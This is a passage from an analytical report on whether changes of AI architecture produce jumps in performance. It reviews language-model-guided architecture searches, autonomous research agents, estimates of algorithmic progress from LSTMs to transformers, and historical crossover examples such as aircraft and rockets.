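| ASI-Arch | DeltaNet | 20 million to 1.3 billion weights | Best design 0.97 points above DeltaNet; Mamba2 0.34 above | Performance, plus a language model's opinion of quality and novelty |
| Genesys | GPT, Mamba2 and RWKV6 (a recurrent design) | 14 to 350 million weights | Best designs beat GPT-2 and Mamba2 on 6 of 9 tests | Performance, after a language model reviews each idea for novelty |
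| AgentNAS | Written by a language model | Networks that fit in 11 GB of graphics memory | Best result on 11 of 17 tasks | Performance |
| EvoTreeNAD | None | Image classifiers | Errors of 2.05% on CIFAR-10 and 15.09% on CIFAR-100 | Performance and small size |

Genesys represents a design as a tree of units. A language model can replace one unit, combine units from two designs or write a whole new block. The system trained 1,062 of its designs. It can cross different families, such as Mamba2 and GPT, but engineers already build hybrids of this kind. Every design must be a block that developers can stack and train by gradient descent, and that does not use later tokens. These requirements exclude architectures such as text diffusion models.

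AgentNAS searches in two stages. First, a language model writes and tests complete networks until it stops making progress. It then turns the best one into a frame with up to 20 slots and up to eight alternatives for each, and a conventional search looks for the best combination. On a task that involves images projected onto a sphere, the first stage reached an error of 45.08%, and the second reduced it to 38.71%. But the first stage alone beat the best published competitor on 10 of the 17 tasks. The second stage keeps most of the overall layout of the network it starts from, so it refines the design without changing the kind of network.

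EvoTreeNAD keeps weak designs as well as good ones and judges a branch by its most successful descendants. Suppose one branch has four designs that score 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and another has four that each score 0.6. The second branch has the higher average, but a rule that compares only the top quarter of each branch would choose the first. Such a search can build on a mediocre design if its descendants do well, whereas a search that accepts only improvements would have dropped it. The reported tests all measure accuracy on image classification, which can improve without a new kind of design.

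### How strong the ASI-Arch result is

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments with small models, the most of any of these searches, and its claims are the boldest. In these experiments, 1,350 candidates beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art among the efficient language models in their own comparison. They then trained five finalists with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens.

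The best finalist averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2. The other four finalists beat DeltaNet by between 0.07 and 0.75 points. These margins are small for such a comparison. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed to improve on DeltaNet, averaged 0.58 points less than DeltaNet. Most of that gap came from one set of yes-or-no questions, on which Gated DeltaNet got 53.98% right and DeltaNet got 60.58%. A single test can therefore move the average by about half of the best finalist's lead over DeltaNet.

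The gain also shrank on new tests. On average, the five finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search, but by only 0.29 points on six others. This drop would be expected if the search had partly selected candidates that happened to do well on its own tests.

The finalists also trained more slowly than DeltaNet, processing 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second, and used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so a comparison at equal training time would favour DeltaNet more.

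Xu and colleagues repeated the search twice in a shorter form and got similar scores. This suggests that the search process is reproducible, but it doesn't test the finalists' small advantage at 1.3 billion weights. An independent group would have to train the finalists and DeltaNet several times each to test that advantage.

Even if the gains are real, the designs remain within linear attention. The best one runs a DeltaNet-style memory alongside short-range paths and uses gates to control how much each contributes. A language model used to classify the sources of the design ideas attributed most to published work or earlier experiments. It attributed 10.1% to the system's own originality, and 6.6% among the 105 best designs. The rules transferred to some extent, with gains of 0.14 to 2.05 points when the system applied them to three other efficient designs.

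The rules of the search discouraged larger departures from existing designs. ASI-Arch discards any candidate whose training loss is more than 10% below the baseline, because such a low loss usually means that a bug lets the model see the tokens it should predict. This rule would also discard a genuine breakthrough of that size. The language model that judges quality rates designs from 1 to 10, with DeltaNet fixed at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at 10, so no candidate can score higher than an existing design.

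The novelty check is also weak evidence of originality. It uses a language model to judge whether the stated motivation for a new design really differs from the five most similar motivations from earlier in the search. A design that engineers have known for years could pass if the search had not tried it yet. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) describes a more careful method for spiking networks, which communicate through brief pulses. It compares the code, the stated rationale and the network's behaviour before training, so a new description alone can't make a familiar design look entirely new. But it too measures novelty against other candidates in the same search, not against published work.

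### Agents that experiment unattended

Other researchers have let a general-purpose agent run small training experiments by itself. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) built on Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch framework. The agent makes one change to a small transformer, trains it for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. The starting network already included the squared ReLU from Primer.

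In 3,106 runs with models of about 8.6 million weights, Wijaya separated the effect of changing the architecture from that of tuning settings such as the learning rate. On English text, architecture changes accounted for 81% of the improvement. On written formulas for drug-like molecules, agents that could only tune the settings did better than agents that could also change the architecture. The successful changes included sharing keys and values between attention heads and adding gates to the fully connected networks, both well established in language models.

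The agents ended up with different architectures for English, proteins and molecules. But when Wijaya transferred 41 of their changes to the other kinds of data, every one worked with less than 1% loss in performance. The differences seem to have come from the order in which the agents happened to try changes.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent through about ten weeks and a hundred experiments. Its task was to improve an unusual vision transformer whose attention compares channels instead of positions in the image. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 26.9 percentage points, of which 21.4 came from the first change the agent kept. That change gave each attention block a small fully connected network, which ordinary transformers have had since 2017.

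Progress nearly stopped after 13 experiments. Of the next 29, only six helped, by an average of 0.17 points. The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers and encouraged it to change the code. This produced more varied ideas and small further gains. Safdar and Saadeldin conclude, however, that the agent selected and adapted published ideas instead of inventing mechanisms. The agent sometimes went against convention. It twice found that one attention head worked better than several in this unusual network, but a published design had already used a single head for the same reason.

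Later, on the larger ImageNet collection, a published method for compressing attention raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. The agent proposed five variations on this method, and all five failed. It repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation, but then proposed another variation.

The researchers attribute much of this caution to their rule of keeping only improvements. This made the search greedy, so the agent could not combine two changes that fail separately but work together. But the agent also avoided bold ideas for a while after one had failed, even when the rules allowed another attempt. This was one run of one agent, so a different model or problem might give a different pattern.

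### Why the results stay close to the start

Narrow search spaces fully explain why DARTS could not find attention. They also explain much of ASI-Arch's result, since it started from DeltaNet and took its background knowledge from about 100 papers on linear attention. But Primer is evidence that narrow spaces are not the whole explanation. Its space was so wide that the search had to start from transformers to get anywhere, yet the search stayed near them.

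Using language models to propose designs reduces the number of useless proposals, but it may also narrow the search again. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) warns that their proposals often favour a small set of patterns from their training data. Even when EvoTreeNAD starts without a network, its language model was trained on text about many of them. A design can therefore be permitted and still have almost no chance of being tried. The instructions for Safdar and Saadeldin's agent listed linear attention and other recurrent ways of mixing channels as options, but the agent never tried them on its own initiative.

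The other common explanation is that searches score candidates at too small a scale, and there is direct evidence that this misleads them. Making the fully connected layers much wider, one of Primer's changes, improved results dramatically at about 35 million weights but helped less in larger models. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent found that mixing pairs of training images hurt performance on CIFAR-10 but improved it on a harder dataset with a larger network. Wijaya trained 20 architectures for five minutes and for two hours, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order.

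Testing on short texts can also hide an architecture's advantage. The Primer search used sequences of 64 tokens. At that length, the attention head in the earlier example stores slightly fewer numbers than its linear-attention counterpart, so a search would not find that linear attention saves memory.

Small tests are sometimes a good guide to larger models. Primer's main gains, for example, grew with scale. ASI-Arch and Genesys also retest promising candidates in larger models, which catches designs that only look good when small. But some improvements show their value only at large scale, and these searches can miss them because a design that looks bad in a small model is never retested in a larger one.

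The evidence partly supports both explanations, but neither is enough on its own. Widening the search space helps only if the search proposes designs from the added part of it. Better proposals, in turn, help only if the score measures their advantages. A search that fixed only one of these problems would probably still return variations on known designs. These conclusions apply to published searches, and companies with far more computing power may have run others without disclosing them.

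### What would count as a new kind of architecture

To show that a search has left its starting family, researchers would have to define the family before the search begins, for example by one of the distance measures discussed earlier. A search would be a strong candidate if it started from transformers and returned a network that kept learning from one text to the next without losing what it had already learned.

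The mechanism would also have to be absent from the literature available to the language model, not just from the earlier candidates. Other groups would have to confirm the benefit at several sizes, with equal compute and an equally well-tuned baseline. A one-point gain on familiar tests would be neither necessary nor sufficient. A new design might at first score slightly worse overall and still do something that no known design can.

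Researchers could also test a search on a discovery that people have already made. They could give it a recurrent translator from early 2014 and a language model trained only on text from before then, and see whether it arrives at attention. Attention would be a fair target even for a greedy search, because it improved the recurrent translator as soon as Bahdanau and colleagues added it. Getting from attention to a network without recurrence would be harder, and the score would have to reward fast training as well as good translations.

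## Measuring whether performance moved smoothly when the architecture changed

No published search has produced a new kind of architecture that displaced an old one, so evidence of how such a change affects performance has to come from changes that people made. The move from the LSTM to the transformer is the best case, because researchers used both for the same job within a few years of each other and published many comparable results. Some researchers have fitted a trend to those results, and others have trained both designs themselves. They disagree widely about how much the transformer contributed, mostly because they make different assumptions about scale.

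### The trend in published results

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, one of newspaper-era English and two drawn from Wikipedia. They started from a scaling law that separates the number of weights N from the number of training tokens D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

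They then assumed that weights and tokens become more effective each year. A weight in a model from year Y counts as e^(a(Y − Y₀)) weights in a model from the reference year Y₀, and tokens get a similar factor. If a were 0.5, a model with 10 million weights would perform like one with 27 million from two years earlier. The fitted values imply that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

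This method can't show that progress was smooth, because it assumes steady exponential progress. Ho and colleagues therefore ran a separate test for a break. They allowed the rate of progress to differ before and after a cutoff year, and tried each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff. Progress was always faster after the cutoff, but only slightly, except in the test for 2017, the year of the transformer, which showed a very pronounced difference. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, since a lasting one should also have shown up at neighbouring cutoffs. They warned, however, that their data were too sparse to rule out a weaker effect.

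The estimate of the transformer's own contribution assumes that it reduces the loss by a fixed percentage. The best fit was 4.6%. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, an older design would have needed about 7.2 times the compute to achieve the same reduction. This factor, called the transformer's compute-equivalent gain, is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

Efficiency gains multiply, so researchers compare their sizes using logarithms. Ho and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. On a log scale, the transformer's 7.2-fold gain accounts for about a fifth of that total (ln 7.2 / ln 22,000 ≈ 0.20). They caution that the total is extrapolated from their trend, and their data show no gain as large as 10,000-fold.

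The transformer's sevenfold gain came in one step, but the frontier was already moving fast. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute doubled every six months. Combined with a halving of compute needs every 8.4 months, this doubles "effective compute" about every 3.5 months. A factor of 7.2 is 2.85 doublings, so by the AI Impacts measure the transformer equaled about ten months of overall progress at the average rate of the period (about six to nineteen months across the confidence interval), which is easy to miss on a noisy graph of perplexity.

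### Does a better design shift the curve or tilt it?

The estimate of 7.2 depends on the assumption that the transformer's percentage advantage is the same for small and large models. Under this assumption, a better design would lower A in the scaling law L(C) = E + A·C^(−α) without changing the exponent α.

Some evidence supported this assumption. Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that the error of LSTM language models falls as a power law as the training data grow, so smooth scaling curves are older than the transformer. They found the same exponent for another recurrent design, the recurrent highway network. If changing the architecture only shifts the curve and leaves the exponent the same, a small experiment can measure the gain at any size.

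However, both of those designs were recurrent. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol trained speech models and found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs. Ho and colleagues found that versions of their model with exponents that changed over time fitted the published results almost as well as their preferred version. We therefore can't tell from the historical data whether the transformer shifted the curve or changed its slope.

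### Training both designs at several sizes

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model on the same web text: a single-layer LSTM of a type available in 2012, a "retro" transformer close to the 2017 design, and a modern transformer with four later improvements. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million weights and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million, so the largest model was less than a quarter the size of the smallest GPT-2. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design, because a rate that suits a transformer might handicap an LSTM.

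They also measured each improvement separately by reverting it in a small modern transformer and checking how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Improvement | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function with a gate | 1.17 times |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sine waves | 1.44 times |
| Normalising before each component instead of after it | 1.87 times |
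| Newer schedule for the learning rate | Less than 1.05 times |
| AdamW instead of a simpler rule for updating weights | 1.67 times |

If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Multiplying the gains also predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured factor was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse than it did in a Model T because the rest of the car does not suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Anyone who adds up a list of published improvements risks overstating progress in the same way.

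The small factors are rough estimates. When the researchers measured the gaps from individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the factor of 1.33 became 2.7 and the factor of 7.9 became 5.9.

The main result comes from the fitted curves. With the irreducible loss fixed at 1.9, the scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. So switching from the LSTM to the transformer raised the exponent a lot, while later improvements to the transformer barely changed it.

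The size of the advantage follows from setting the two losses equal. If the transformer uses compute C, the LSTM that matches it needs R times as much, where

R = K · C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ K · C^0.39

and K is a constant that depends on the fits. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The published fits, which are rounded, put the advantage at about 6 for a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations, 15 for 10¹⁶ and 37 for 10¹⁷. Extended downwards, the two curves meet near 10¹³ operations, and below that point the LSTM would be the better design.

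If developers had switched architectures exactly where the two curves cross, performance would not have jumped. It would only have started improving faster, which is the kind of change Thomas Kwa thought he saw in the perplexity graph. Developers who switch later, with more compute, also get a jump. By the same fits, the advantage at 10¹⁹ operations, a little less than the larger 2017 transformer used, was already well over 100-fold. That would be about two years of overall progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured, compared with about fourteen months for someone working at 10¹⁶ operations. But the figure for 10¹⁹ is extrapolated, and the comparison is with a 2012-style LSTM, not with the best recurrent networks of 2017.

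### The total, extended to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues used these curves to estimate how much algorithms had improved for a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for frontier training compute in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
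| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The gain in the second row came from a better balance between model size and training data, not from a new architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers should increase training data about as fast as model size. The earlier mistake reduced efficiency more at larger scales. Most of the gain in the third row is a factor of 2 for the mixture of experts, a figure Gundlach and colleagues took from other papers.

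The total amounts to improvement by a factor of about 2.1 a year, compared with 2.83 a year for the estimate of 22,000. They think better data, tokenisers and many small innovations might explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap. An earlier version of the paper, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure.

The transformer's share rises from 20% in the work of Ho and colleagues to 72% here, largely because the two groups treat scale differently. Frontier compute grew every year, so if the transformer's advantage grows with compute, it also grew every year. In a model where that advantage is fixed, the only other term is time, so the growth appears as progress over time and looks like the result of many later inventions.

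### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The tilt is well measured within the range of the experiments. The curves fit the results closely, and the transformer's exponent of 0.093 agrees with the one an independent group found using the same tokeniser. The estimate for 2023 is much less well supported.

According to the fits, an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ operations to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²², which is about 100 million times as many as the largest LSTM in the study used. Extrapolating that far greatly magnifies small errors in the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents up and down by 25%. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain of 3,360 ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they fixed the curve's coefficient instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two gains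 that depend on scale always made up most of the total.

The choice of LSTM also affects the comparison. Networks with one layer did better than those with two at every size, so one layer was the right choice for small models, but it may be too few for large ones. Google's 2016 translator used much deeper stacks with the help of skip connections. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test LSTMs of that kind, which might have had a steeper curve. They also acknowledge that developers spent years learning how to scale transformers and that almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Some of the measured difference between the designs may therefore come from how well people know how to train them.

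All the models read passages of only 128 tokens, which probably understates the transformer's strength on long texts. The LSTM's training was also limited, because the error signal passed back through at most 32 tokens. These experiments can't show which limit mattered more.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, accepts that dependence on scale explains part of the trend he measured. But he objects to extrapolating so far from one small study, partly because the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. He also notes that the earlier version of the results implies an annual rate far below his own best guess. Including training after the initial text-prediction stage, he guesses a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

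### One switch that looks like steady progress

If the transformer's advantage does grow with compute, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older design serves as the reference. A company might train a transformer with a mixture of experts every year, keeping the same design and training method while its compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of its models would then grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, though the rounded exponents given above yield 73%, so the exact number is uncertain. Efficiency would not grow at all relative to dense transformers, which use all their weights for every token. The table starts from an arbitrary advantage of 100 over LSTMs and uses the estimate of 2 for the mixture of experts.

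| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, relative to year 1 | 1 | 4.1 | 17 | 69 | 283 |
| Efficiency relative to LSTMs | 100 | 163 | 266 | 433 | 706 |
| Efficiency relative to dense transformers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An analyst who compared these models with LSTMs would report smooth exponential progress in algorithms and might well predict more. But nobody at the company has invented anything since the first year, and the apparent progress would stop as soon as the company stopped buying processors.

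The models improve whichever reference the analyst chooses, since their loss falls each year as compute grows. The choice only affects how much of that improvement the analyst credits to algorithms and how much to compute. But it matters a great deal when forecasters extrapolate the two separately and then multiply them, as they often do.

So, in the argument between Ruthenis and his critics, a steady trend in efficiency can hide a single break in design, as the scores of the hypothetical Laboratory B did. Someone has to retrain the old designs to check whether there was such a break.

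### Punctuated progress or steady work on data

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest", with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. They add that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures. The evidence for that is thin, because the study contains only one change of architecture. Their conclusion also concerns when people had the important ideas. As the table shows, the benefits of ideas that come at irregular intervals can still arrive smoothly.

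In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion. He regards the 8-month halving time as mostly an artefact of the switch to transformers and the later correction of the balance between model size and data. He estimates the gain from the rest of the core algorithm at perhaps 10 times, which is only about 30% a year. He takes most of his evidence from Gundlach and colleagues, so this isn't independent confirmation.

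Byrnes's post is more useful on what efficiency measures leave out. He sets aside the inventions that made long inputs practical, because he doesn't know how to put a number on them. He also separates out engineering that keeps processors busy. This work can make training several times faster, but the gains end once the processors are fully used. Some of it also only makes up for losses. If a company buys more processors, sees use fall from 60% to 40% of capacity, and then gets it back to 60%, its engineers have made training 1.5 times as efficient. An outsider who has already counted the new processors at full value should not count that gain again.

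Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also distinguish advances that need large amounts of compute from those that help at any scale, and they place the transformer in the first group. They estimate its compute gain at 20 to 50 times, using the training compute figures that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. The best earlier system in that comparison was a group of convolutional networks, so the estimate is weak evidence about the gain over LSTMs. Part of the estimated gain also comes from comparing the compute for training several models with the compute for training one.

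Their own experiments used transformers with about 50 and 110 million weights.

| Change to the model | Efficiency at 50 million weights | Efficiency at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values shared between attention heads | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Normalisation, rotary encoding and faster attention code together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

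The two forms of attention at the top wasted compute in the smaller model but little in the larger one, which fits the idea that some advances need scale. But the combined gain from the changes that Sanderson and colleagues class as independent of compute fell by almost half in the larger model. The experiments covered only two model sizes and a fixed number of training steps, so this decline might not continue in larger models. Still, it suggests that the two groups are less distinct than their labels imply.

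Another explanation for the smooth trend is that people kept improving the training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They could not compare losses because loss depends on the text, which they varied.

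At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. Byrnes had guessed at a similar split for nanochat, the cheap reproduction of GPT-2, attributing a factor of about 8 to better data and about 5 to the learning algorithm.

Patel and Han's gains do not multiply either. Changing data and recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives about 44 times (12.0 × 3.7). Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because their effects on test scores roughly add up, but the gains are not independent when measured in compute.

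Their result doesn't contradict the large role of the transformer, because it covers the years after the switch. The 2019 recipe, GPT-2, is already a transformer. The result is also consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that changes to the model since then have brought modest gains in efficiency at small scale. Better data is a continuing source of improvement separate from architecture, so a company could keep its design fixed and still make steady progress by filtering its text better.

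Patel and Han warn against reading their result as proof that work on models hardly mattered. They think that work mattered mainly because it made larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. A comparison at 10¹⁹ operations can't measure this, because the old recipes still run at that size. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. If so, data would contribute less than a factor of 12 at the frontier.

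The three explanations can all be partly true. Perhaps the transformer provided a large gain that grew with compute, better data provided a steady gain, and engineering changes made it possible to keep scaling. In his later post, Anson Ho thinks that data and dependence on scale are both important, but doubts that either fully explains the numbers. He compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency grew 10 times a year, as he guesses, the newer model would be a million times as efficient, although the two designs don't look that different. An experiment that varied architecture, data and scale together could separate their contributions, but nobody has published one at anything near frontier scale.

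### The choices that decide the verdict

Whether performance moved smoothly through the change of architecture depends on four choices, and an analyst should make them before looking at the results.

The choice of metric can change both the size of a step and its direction. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the loss by 4.6%, which is equivalent to reducing the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. In Patel and Han's experiments, a later recipe called NeoX did worse than GPT-2's on the multiple-choice tests at the largest budget, but better when they measured loss on a fixed set of educational web text. An analyst who lets input length vary will also measure faster progress than one who holds it fixed. Ho and colleagues estimate that longer inputs reduced the loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as better algorithms did.

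How much a new design helps depends on the scale of training. For models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms gave a total gain of about 20 times, less than the 32 times that ten years of Moore's law would bring through cheaper hardware. For frontier models, they estimate a gain in the thousands.

The choice of **reference model** matters whenever a new design changes the scaling exponent. A claim such as "algorithms improve threefold every year" is incomplete unless it names the reference model. For a forecast, the most useful one is usually the design developers use now, because their models may already include the gains over an abandoned design.

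An analyst also has to choose whether to measure the frontier or the typical system. Ho and colleagues fitted their trend to a broad set of published models, so a sudden advance by one laboratory would be a single point among many. They also assume that everyone has equally good algorithms at a given date. But laboratories with more compute often have better algorithms, which makes it hard to separate the effects of compute and algorithms. Anson Ho reports in Epoch AI's newsletter that Parker Whitfill has argued this bias could have made the measured growth rate up to nine times too high.

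For a question about general AI, the relevant curve is probably the best result available at each date, with whatever compute the leading developers have. On that curve, with performance measured by loss, Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the transformer's arrival was worth about ten months of progress. An analyst who counted only jumps of at least a year would call that continuous. The upper end of Ho and colleagues' range, nineteen months, would pass the one-year threshold, and so would the larger advantage that Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply for 2017.

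## When design and performance part ways

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the transformer's arrival was equivalent to only about ten months of ordinary progress, although it replaced the main operation in every layer of the network. In the LessWrong thread, Ruthenis guessed that new technologies so often replace old ones without a jump in performance because they start out very bad, even though they look promising in theory. People tinker with prototypes for years, and buyers switch as soon as one is marginally better than the incumbent. The best available performance therefore rises only slightly at the switch, even though the new design does not descend from the old one.

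### A newcomer that overtakes from below

Suppose the incumbent design starts with a performance of 1 and improves 3-fold a year. The newcomer starts 30 times worse but improves 10-fold a year. It therefore closes the gap by a factor of 10/3 each year, and catches up when

(10/3)ᵗ = 30, so t = ln 30 / ln(10/3) ≈ 2.8 years

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 |
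| Newcomer | 0.03 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 33 | 333 | 3,333 |
| Frontier | 1 | 3 | 9 | 33 | 333 | 3,333 |

The two designs perform equally well at the crossing, so the frontier doesn't jump. In year 3 it is only about ten weeks ahead of the old trend. But it now grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which is 2.1 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Plotting both designs shows the new one catching up from the start, almost three years before anything unusual appears in a plot of only the best system.

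The slope change is not guaranteed either. If the newcomer slows to 3-fold a year just after it takes the lead, the frontier continues almost as before, and readers can't tell from the scores that the design has changed. If it slows before it catches up, it never takes over, and few people will remember it. Ruthenis's guess describes the newcomers that succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how often a promising but bad design overtakes a good one.

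### What turns a crossing into a jump

If the newcomer enters the contest d years after becoming the better design, it enters with a lead of (10/3)ᵈ and the frontier jumps. The incumbent improves threefold each year, so the jump equals ln((10/3)ᵈ)/ln 3, or about 1.1d years of the incumbent's progress.

A laboratory could cause such a delay by working in secret. If it hid the new architecture for one year after it overtook the old one, the frontier would rise 3.3-fold on the day of release, equal to 1.1 years of progress at the old rate. A ten-year jump would require about nine years of secrecy. If the new architecture improved 100-fold a year, it would catch up in just under a year, and each further year of secrecy would add 3.2 years to the jump instead of 1.1.

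A sudden increase in compute can have the same effect. Researchers usually test new designs with little compute, so the newcomer's score of 3.3 in year 2 may come from a small experiment. If a company then gives it 100 times as much compute and its performance rises in proportion, it will score 333, which is 37 times the incumbent's score and a jump of 3.3 years. If performance grows only with the square root of compute, the lead is 3.7-fold and the jump is 1.2 years. Both results assume that the incumbent could not have used the extra compute equally well. If it could, the frontier would have jumped without any new design.

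The delay can also come from a minimum requirement unrelated to the measure being plotted. Grace (2020), reporting on a large AI Impacts study of past technologies, gives the example of crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average for ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But a non-stop flight needed a range of about 1,600 miles, and aircraft kept getting faster before they could fly that far. When Alcock and Brown crossed in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

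AI Impacts equates that fourfold jump to 351 years of progress, a large number because ships had improved slowly. Suppose an incumbent improves by 2% a year, a newcomer improves by 10%, and the newcomer enters 16 years after the crossing. Its lead is about 3.3-fold, the same as after one year of secrecy in the first example, but that lead equals 61 years of the incumbent's progress instead of 1.1. The size of a jump in years therefore depends partly on how slowly the old technology was improving.

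### Cars, refrigerators and rockets

Ruthenis named cars, refrigerators and spacecraft as technologies that nobody developed by improving the best existing technology. His opponent accepted this but thought that only rockets had caused a jump in performance.

He estimated that early cars barely beat horses. He also thought that the rate at which long-distance travel in the United States was getting faster had probably less than doubled after cars arrived, because roads, ships and railways were already improving. AI Impacts did not measure the change from horses to cars. Its nearest data are land speed records, which show no jump of more than ten years' progress against a single linear trend. But just after the first jet-propelled vehicle, the record's yearly increase went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour. This is a good example of a new design changing the rate of progress, but it compares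 jet vehicles with earlier record cars, so it doesn't test the claim about horses.

His account of refrigeration fits the crossover model well, because the new technology started out bad and gradually became good. Merchants first shipped natural ice from Maine, then early machines made ice that was sometimes contaminated with ammonia, and better machines followed. But he gave no data on prices or quality over time, and AI Impacts has no case study of refrigeration, so this example too is only plausible.

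Of the three, only rockets have been measured directly, and the measurements support him. According to AI Impacts (2015), the study's main report, last updated in 2021, a German V-2 rocket in 1942 produced a jump in the altitude of man-made objects equal to 120 years of progress at the previous rate. The first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957, produced a jump of about 500 years in the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic.

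The altitude figure is less impressive than it looks. The 1942 rocket reached 85 kilometres, twice the height of shells from the Paris Gun, a giant German cannon of 1918. Another V-2 doubled the record in 1944, but this jump equalled only 11 years of progress at the past rate, presumably because the past trend now included the recent gains. Grace does not count either V-2 among the clear departures from trend. She suggests that if rockets improved steadily and faster than everything else, the overall altitude record would bend sharply upward when they took the lead, as in the crossover model.

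The missile's jump in speed was real, but it happened because a missile needs a minimum speed to cross the Atlantic at all. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start fast enough to cover the whole distance. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' series flew at 288. The first missile to cross therefore had to break the record by a wide margin. Someone could have predicted the jump by plotting rocket speeds separately, but not from the record for Atlantic crossings alone.

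### From chimpanzees to humans

In the opposite case, a small change in design produces a large change in performance. The usual example is human evolution. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, too recently for natural selection to have added many genes, yet only humans build nuclear power stations.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated what follows from this. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects sudden progress, while Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects fast but continuous progress. Yudkowsky concluded that some small design changes greatly increase capability. In his view, a system with 95% of a later system's technology may have much less than 10% of its impact. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which added little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend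 in Go performance.

Christiano had already answered the argument from evolution in his essay "Takeoff Speeds". He wrote that selection produces continuous change on the measure it selects for, but other abilities can change very quickly. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction in their own environment, not for skill at science or technology, so there may have been simple changes that would have made them much better at both. But AI developers select for usefulness, so they will find and sell moderately useful systems first.

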